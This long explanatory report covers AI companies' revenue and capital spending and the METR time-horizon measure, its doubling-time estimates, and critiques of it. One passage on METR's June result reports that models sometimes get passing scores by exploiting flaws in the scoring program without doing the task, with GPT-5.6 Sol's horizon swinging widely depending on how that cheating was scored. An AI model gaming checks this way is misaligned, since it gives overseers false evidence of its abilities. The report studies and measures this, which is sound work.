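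### The case that revenue can fund more doublings

Anthropic's accounts contain the best evidence that AI can pay for its own growth. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or more than $2 earned per dollar spent (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

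Most of Anthropic's reported net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operating loss for those six months was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

Cloud companies report strong demand as well. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48 percent. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion and blamed the cut on other companies delivering capacity late.

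Investors have also put up more money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

### What could stop the growth

Developers have promised to buy far more computing capacity than their current revenue could pay for. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases total about $900 billion, mostly for computing, and about half of that is due by the end of 2030. That half averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate of $81 billion in October.

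At the second quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs, Anthropic would need about $220 billion of revenue a year to match that spending. That is less than one and a half doublings from October's run rate, which doesn't look far for a company whose revenue has been doubling in months. But Tully notes that 70 percent of the value of its main infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay that share even if it doesn't get the customers it expects.

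The company may find some of its existing revenue hard to keep. It estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service, probably including other AI laboratories that use Claude's answers to train their own models.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, so the company spent more than $2 for every dollar of revenue. Revenue grew faster than the loss, but OpenAI still depends on investors for about half of its spending.

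The data center owners have committed even more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised more than $3 trillion in future leases and purchases, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, about eight times its level a year earlier. Some of these contracts run for up to 30 years, so the total isn't comparable to one year's capex. The contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely, because the companies have already agreed to pay, but they also raise the losses if demand falls short.

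Much of the money will have to come from lenders and shareholders. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian article that draws on bank forecasts. The article also reports Bank of America's projection that the largest cloud companies will spend $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they take in.

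Shareholders have begun to object. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent after its third-quarter results, and the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4 percent on November 5, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) notes. Prospective investors cut their valuations of Anthropic from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion, but its shares rose on their first day of trading.

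Suppliers provide some of the financing, which critics call circular. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's revenue rises by $10 billion although no customer has paid for an AI product. Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Microsoft were among the investors who bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic. They also rent computing capacity to it and buy its products.

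These arrangements make the suppliers' sales weaker evidence of demand for AI. They don't explain most of Anthropic's latest fundraising, since the public offering brought in three times as much as the private sale. The larger danger is that the companies would all run short of money at the same time. A Chinese account of the spending, 金融界's *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026), points out that the cloud companies' investments pay off only if OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising enough to honor their contracts.

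Physical supply could slow the growth even if funding does not. A shortage of memory chips has raised costs even at Apple, which has largely stayed out of the race to build data centers. The largest AI data centers need nearly a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million US homes, and Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size takes about 2.1 years to build. Companies must therefore commit to sites, equipment and power well before they know whether customers will want the capacity. At its current growth rate, capex would rise 3.3-fold in that time.

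The capacity of the largest AI data center may soon grow more slowly. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion data center to have capacity equivalent to 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2, the largest site in November 2026. If nobody builds a larger site than Hyperion by then, the capacity of the largest data center will have doubled every 11 months instead of every seven months, as it has recently.

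### What would show which case is right

Capex in 2027 is the simplest test of whether this growth continues. Another year of 77 percent growth would bring the four companies to about $1.3 trillion. Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion would be a record, but growth would slow markedly, with the doubling time rising from 15 months to 26. Forecasts for 2026 were far too low, so a forecast of slower growth isn't strong evidence that growth will slow.

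If capex falls short, prices should help show why. If supply is the limit, chips and rented computing capacity will stay expensive and companies will keep reporting orders they can't fill, as Microsoft did in October. If demand is the limit, rental prices will fall faster than improvements in chips would account for, and companies will try to resell or cancel capacity they have reserved. If financing is the limit, borrowing costs will rise and share sales will fail, possibly while customers still want more capacity.

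For the developers, the ratio of revenue to computing costs is more informative than the run rate. Revenue can fund further doublings if Anthropic's ratio stays near 2 as its new contracts take effect, and if OpenAI's losses shrink while its revenue grows. If the ratio falls back toward 1, outside investors will be paying for the growth again.

According to an unnamed source cited by The Paypers, OpenAI told investors that its revenue run rate would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. The run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, so it would have to grow 40 percent in December. Unnamed sources also expected Anthropic's run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. That would require 23 percent growth over November and December, slightly slower than its pace since May.

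## Doubling times for the length of tasks AI can do, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed a measure of what AI can do, which compute, prices and revenue don't show. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

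Many readers took this as a Moore's law for AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, mention a *New York Times* article that made the comparison, but note that Moore's law concerns a physical quantity that people can measure directly, while every point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from three to seven months, depending on the tasks and models included.

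### How METR measures a time horizon

METR defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

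The original test suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. People needed nine minutes to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The longest take eight hours or more. Software scores every task.

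To time the tasks, METR used skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

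Each model then attempts each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to the model's results, in which its chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are variations on each other, so tasks in large families get less weight.

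The last step is to plot the horizons of the record-setting models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### A worked example

Suppose an imaginary model gets these results:

| Length of task | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 percent | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 50 percent | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 20 percent | 1 to 4 |

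The 50 percent horizon is one hour. Making a task four times as long divides the odds of success by four, so β is 1. Real results never lie exactly on a curve, so a computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

The same curve gives the length of task that the model completes 80 percent of the time:

80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With β at 1, the 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes, as in the table. If success fell off more gradually, with β at 0.6, the 50 percent horizon could still be one hour, but the 80 percent horizon would be only six minutes.

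Suppose this model came out a year after one with a 15-minute horizon and a year before one with an eight-hour horizon. The horizon grew 32-fold in 24 months, which is five doublings, and the fitted line gives a doubling time of 4.8 months. If the line starts at the second model instead, it covers three doublings in 12 months, and the doubling time is 4 months.

### From seven months to three

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted the doubling time more than any single horizon, because if the one-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long but the doubling time hardly changes.

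Even then, o3 lay above the line. Growth seemed faster among models from 2024 and 2025, but there were only seven of them. By January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that task length had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. METR also warned in the same note that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

That month METR also released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and refitted the trend.

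| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth per year, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The 2019 row is a weak test of the new suite because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023. In the other two rows, the change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320 minutes, so the two models are now 6.5 doublings apart instead of 5.7. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and considers the revised suite better.

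The estimated doubling time depends even more on the starting year than on the tasks. After two years, growth at the rate since 2024 would produce a horizon six times as long as growth at the rate since 2023 would. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the doubling time since 2024, which is based on fewer models over a shorter period.

Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it does over most of the range, but that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that range, so about three of the 6.5 doublings between it and Claude Opus 4.5 came before the horizon reached 30 minutes. Those doublings may have taken much less progress than the later ones. They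 don't dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially.

### Models that outgrew the tasks

In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50 percent, the suite must include enough tasks the model fails, and few remained.

Without them, METR could only roughly estimate the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. Its estimate was about 12 hours, twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

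In March, METR (2026) reported that it had just corrected a mistake in its software, a penalty on steep curves that had made every fitted curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its horizon depends on how far the curve extends before it falls to 50 percent, and a shallower curve extends further. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less.

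The same weakness produces odd results even without the mistake. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy for it, and those failures also flatten the curve. When METR recalculated the model's 50 percent horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed record was strictly better.

A handful of tasks can also change the result. METR has published about 15 percent of the suite and keeps the rest private. Without the published tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40 percent, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. Opus 4.6 is especially good at making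 programs run better.

In May, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had published GPT-5's result nine months earlier, and the revised suite gives that model a horizon of 214 minutes. From there, the horizon would have reached about 9 hours by May if it doubled every 196 days, 15 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 30 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The Mythos result therefore counts against the seven-month trend but can't distinguish between the two faster ones. This comparison assumes that GPT-5's true horizon was near the middle of its interval of 117 to 480 minutes.

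METR's June result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to interpret. Models sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses software to search for such runs, and its staff then review them and decide how to score them. Sol's horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. That is a difference of at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling, so the estimate can't be used to calculate a trend.

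### Few long tasks, and few people to time them

METR has trouble adding long tasks because someone has to do them first. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, the lengths of 29 percent of tasks in the whole suite come from an expert's judgment, and no task is longer than 30 hours.

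METR compared these estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. It concluded that 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80 percent of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, so the best models seem to complete longer tasks than they do. METR's rough correction lowers the horizons of the leading models by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

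Another source of error works in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, so a task that defeats most people can appear short if the one person who solved it was quick. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

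Neither correction has much effect on the doubling time. If every task were really twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. If only the newest model's horizon were too high, by METR's 30 percent, correcting it would remove half a doubling from the 7.7 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 and lengthen the doubling time by about 7 percent. The doubling time also changed by less than 10 percent in every variation ErnestScribbler tested.

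An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler points to one that outsiders can't check without more data from METR. If stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the true horizon has been growing faster than METR reports.

### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

Much of the criticism of METR's chart concerns the 50 percent standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that generative AI's main problem is reliability, which a measure requiring only 50 percent success doesn't address. He adds that Mythos exhausted METR's tasks only by that low standard, and that requiring 80 or 95 percent success would leave plenty of room for improvement.

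Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. For Opus 4.5, METR first reported 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of almost 11 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). With these figures, the formula in the worked example gives a β of about 0.58, and the same curve would put the 95 percent horizon at two minutes. That last figure is unreliable because it depends on how often a model fails trivial tasks, and METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure high success rates.

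Toby Ord examined the gap in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate would decay like a radioactive element, and the 50 percent horizon would be its half-life. The 80 percent horizon would then be

h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × h,

or about a third as long. The gaps METR measured are wider than that.

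One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all models, 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts ended in all successes or all failures.

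This partly answers Marcus. A 50 percent horizon mostly means that a model can do about half of the tasks of a given length, many of them every time. Such a model is more useful than one that fails at random, provided the user can tell in advance which tasks it can do. As Marcus argues, a user who can't tell still faces even odds on each new task.

The choice of standard matters much less for the trend. In the original data, the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50 percent horizon every 207 days. At that rate, if 80 percent horizons are a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons, they reach a given length about 16 months later. METR's correction in March also raised the 80 percent horizons, and fitting other reasonable curves would raise them further, in some cases to double the published figure.

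### Whether growth has started to level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in a February 2026 preprint from the University of Pennsylvania, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, that METR's data fit a slowdown as well as they fit exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, which rises fastest at its inflection point, halfway to its final height. Their fit put that point at June 6, 2025.

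By Ge and colleagues' measure, the sigmoid fit far better than METR's line, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they calculated the errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. In minutes, a 10 percent error on a three-hour horizon counts for more than completely missing every model before GPT-4. The comparison therefore shows mainly that the sigmoid passes close to the last few points. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

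METR objects to fitting sigmoids because the first half of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a reason to distrust any particular ceiling, including a distant one.

Later models provide a better test. The models released on either side of June 2025, o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the original suite. The inflection point is at half the final height, so the fitted curve must level off between three and four hours. Ge and colleagues' data ended in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at just under three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 set the next record, 4 hours and 49 minutes on the same suite, which METR published in December, before their paper came out.

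That result alone was weak evidence, because its interval started at 110 minutes. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos are conclusive, even after allowing for the revised suite, which gives somewhat longer horizons for recent models (55 percent longer for GPT-5). Raising the ceiling by 55 percent brings it to between five and six hours, well below the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 and about a third of the 16 hours that METR considers a minimum for Mythos.

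Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to test, in which the horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. This resembles Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, except that nothing in the model guarantees that a new technology will arrive when the old one levels off. In their fit, the inflection point was November 2024 for the underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning.

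This second forecast stays close to METR's original trend until early July 2026, then levels off. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's trend implied a horizon of about six and a half hours by then. Mythos had reached more than twice that two months earlier, so both forecasts were too low over the only period with results to compare them against. It is harder to tell whether growth slowed after July, because METR's tasks could no longer measure it.

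Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points looks roughly exponential until the last one levels off. But growth slows each time a component levels off, so such a curve can only bend downward on a logarithmic chart, and METR's estimates have bent upward since 2024. The model Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can reproduce this because it applies the reasoning factor only to AI models trained to reason, so a new technology can push the curve up when it appears. Their argument that exponential growth needs new breakthroughs may be right, but a single breakthrough was enough to speed it up.

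### Whether growth has accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures. These were the logarithm of METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

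Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which for METR's data means a constant doubling time. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed a single break at any date. The other five curved upward, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve will always fit past data more closely, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early models only, used it to predict the later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. The main score was the average prediction error over the following six months. Epoch also checked whether dropping a single model would change which curve scored best, and repeated the analysis with different rules for choosing models.

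Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, including METR's. On all three, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast. For example, if other models' time horizons doubled every eight months, reasoning models' would double every three to four. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

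WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained their models for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to reliably detect a break in the trend.

The analysis supports METR's faster recent trends, but it doesn't test the claim that growth is leveling off. None of the eight curves was a sigmoid, and Epoch prevented the upward curves from bending down, so a slowdown could show up only as a flatter second line. The three measures that accelerated also consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by rewarding answers that software has checked.

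Two other organizations' results also suggest that progress has sped up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can do doubles every 8 months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, which raises growth from 2.8x to 5.9x a year, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend. At Anthropic, an internal benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to a METR review described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

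Like METR's chart, the cybersecurity tasks and Anthropic's index favor work with a clear result. They are better evidence that AI is improving faster at such work than that it is improving faster at everything.

### Work that software cannot score

To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while someone works on the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

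METR also tested models on a few real changes to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the people who maintained the code, and the models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore compares its horizons with what a new hire or freelancer could do. Measured against an experienced employee working on familiar code, the horizon would be two to four doublings shorter.

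In November 2026, METR updated the chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence on how far AI might speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but much weaker results on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

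These results show that the models are behind on such work, but one round of testing can't show how fast they are catching up. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they are catching up slowly. He cites OpenAI's figures on how its own staff use AI for research, in which the length of task that AI completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict.

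Naam's evidence comes from real work, which METR's tasks only imitate. But it covers only four months at one company, and the faster METR trends predict only about one doubling in that time. Employees also tend to give a better system harder tasks, which can hold down its measured success even as it improves. METR avoids that problem by giving every model the same tasks, but it has to replace them whenever they become too easy for the models.

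## What a doubling-time claim must state to be testable

Naam and METR disagree about how fast AI is improving partly because they measure different things, and a doubling time alone doesn't show what was measured. "AI doubles every seven months" could refer to the length of tasks AI can complete, the size of data centers or chip sales, and whoever makes the claim can switch measures if the first grows more slowly than claimed. A claim is testable if a skeptic can work out, before the data arrive, which measurements would prove it wrong. For a doubling time, that requires ten pieces of information.

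| What to state | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The quantity and its unit | Switching between measures that grow at different rates |
| A ratio scale | Calling something "twice as much" when its zero is arbitrary |
| The items counted | Comparing a record holder with a group, or adding items partway through |
| Stock or flow | Taking growth in yearly sales for growth in the total |
| The data window | Presenting a few unusually fast years as the normal rate |
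| The fit and its interval | Treating an estimate as exact |
| A rival curve | Taking a good fit as proof when another curve fits as well |
| The inputs assumed to keep growing | Extending a trend past the point where its funding runs out |
| The end date | Defending a late forecast forever, or extending a sound one until it is absurd |
| The result that would count as failure | Explaining away every miss |

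### Units and items

Broadcom supplies Google with AI chips called TPUs. In the third quarter of 2026, it shipped about 65 percent more of them than in the quarter before. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, because the newer chips are more powerful. If both growth rates continued, Broadcom's quarterly shipments would double every three months in computing power and about every four months in number of chips.

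The doubling time for data centers also depends on what is measured. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled only every ten months. The two rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has improved about 1.4x a year. A power company that planned for the seven-month figure would build far too much power capacity.

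Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI chip sales*, this means dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures what chips could do at full speed, so the total would be the same even if many of them sat idle for a year.

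Two doubling times can be equal even though they describe different quantities. Epoch found that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, and Pilz and colleagues found the same for the speed of leading AI supercomputers. Neither result confirms the other, because the first covers all the AI chips sold in a quarter and the second covers the ten fastest machines of their time.

### Why "twice as much" needs a true zero

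Doubling is meaningful only for quantities measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Transistor counts, money and computing power are all measured on ratio scales. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal differences but ratios mean nothing. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees.

A model that scores 40 percent on a benchmark answers twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 20 percent, but it isn't necessarily twice as skilled, and skill is what people usually care about. Going from 20 to 40 percent might take less improvement in skill than going from 90 to 95 percent.

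The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to solve part of this problem by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 of them. No single benchmark is useful for long, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch therefore links old benchmarks to new ones through the models that have taken both, much as examiners compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

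expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all the values of C, D and α together from the scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. The values of C are the models' ECI scores.

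Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope, α, with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39 percent | 25 percent |
| 145 | 49 percent | 48 percent |
| 150 | 59 percent | 72 percent |

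Raising a score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same gain in benchmark score can correspond to very different gains in ECI.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so it doesn't determine where the scale's zero lies. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 166, or 11 percent more than GPT-5. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 for the two reference models, Astra would have scored 66, or 32 percent more than GPT-5, with the same benchmark results. Because percentage growth depends on the chosen reference scores, ECI has no doubling time. Epoch calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into benchmark scores.

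A rise from 140 to 145 on Epoch's scale counts as the same improvement as a rise from 145 to 150 only because Epoch assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order but change the gaps between them.

Benchmark data can also yield several scales instead of one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026) rebuilt Epoch's index to allow for several kinds of ability and found four, which it labels fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Models had passed every human group in the comparison on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence. Epoch's own results also vary by field. In September 2026, Astra led Anthropic's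 Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A claim about "AI capability" can therefore change with the mix of benchmarks, even if the models stay the same.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same curve

Models that score higher on ECI also have longer METR time horizons, and ECI closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon. On ordinary axes, however, progress looks steady on ECI and explosive on the time horizon, because ECI has risen nearly linearly, with a steeper slope since 2024, while the horizon has risen exponentially.

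This follows from how METR calculates a horizon. Its formula for the chance of success on a task of length t, for a model with horizon h, can also be written as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t))).

This is Epoch's formula with ln h as the model's capability, ln t as the task's difficulty and β as the slope. The main difference is that Epoch publishes C, the counterpart of ln h, while METR publishes h itself. If C rises in a straight line, e^C rises exponentially.

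By Epoch's formula, a linear rise in ECI also implies exponential growth in the odds of success on a benchmark, but the doubling time depends on the benchmark. The odds double with every 3.3 ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and with every 8.7 points on WeirdML. From GPT-5 to Astra, the top ECI score rose 16 points in 13 months. That rise implies that the odds doubled every 2.7 months on ARC-AGI and every 7 months on WeirdML.

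METR's results can be described either as a time horizon that doubles every seven months or as a raw score that rises about 6 percentage points every seven months. The raw score is the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, and it rises so little with each doubling because the tasks vary widely in length. They range from two seconds to 30 hours, which is 15.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would bring another 6.4 percent of them within reach.

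It is hard to treat the time horizon as a measure of general capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released about three months later, had one of about 12 hours. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined. It raised the raw score by about 8 points.

The exponential growth in AI time horizons may reflect how human task times scale as much as how AI improves. The time people need seems to multiply, rather than add up, as tasks get harder, and differences between people work the same way. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff to change the same code, but nobody concluded that the staff were 5 to 18 times as capable. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that masters slightly harder tasks each month will show an exponentially growing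 horizon.

The overlap between the two scales also weakens the evidence that progress sped up in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, proposes using the scale to detect sudden accelerations, such as those AI might cause by automating its own development. But many of ECI's benchmarks date from 2024 or later and focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models were especially good. METR's suite has a similar break between single quick actions and tasks with many steps. On tasks with many steps, steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump in the share of tasks completed. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 12 percent of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes it 36 percent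 of the time.

So the two measures may share a distortion instead of confirming each other. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so its steady trend fits this explanation, but the trend may only reflect that models weren't trained for the benchmark's conditions.

### What a longer task is worth

Task length has a meaning that ECI points lack, because it has a true zero and an eight-hour task takes a person twice as long as a four-hour one, whatever axis the chart uses. Employers buy labor by the hour, so it is natural to measure the length of the work a model can take over. If a hard task consists of several easier ones, each of which consists of several easier still, length should multiply with each level of difficulty. The exponential would then reflect how work is organized, and METR would be right to report it.

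A model with twice the horizon won't necessarily feel twice as good to use. Its user may have to step in half as often, but each time there is about twice as much work to check, and the mistakes are harder to find. On projects much longer than the model's horizon, the overall gain in speed could be small.

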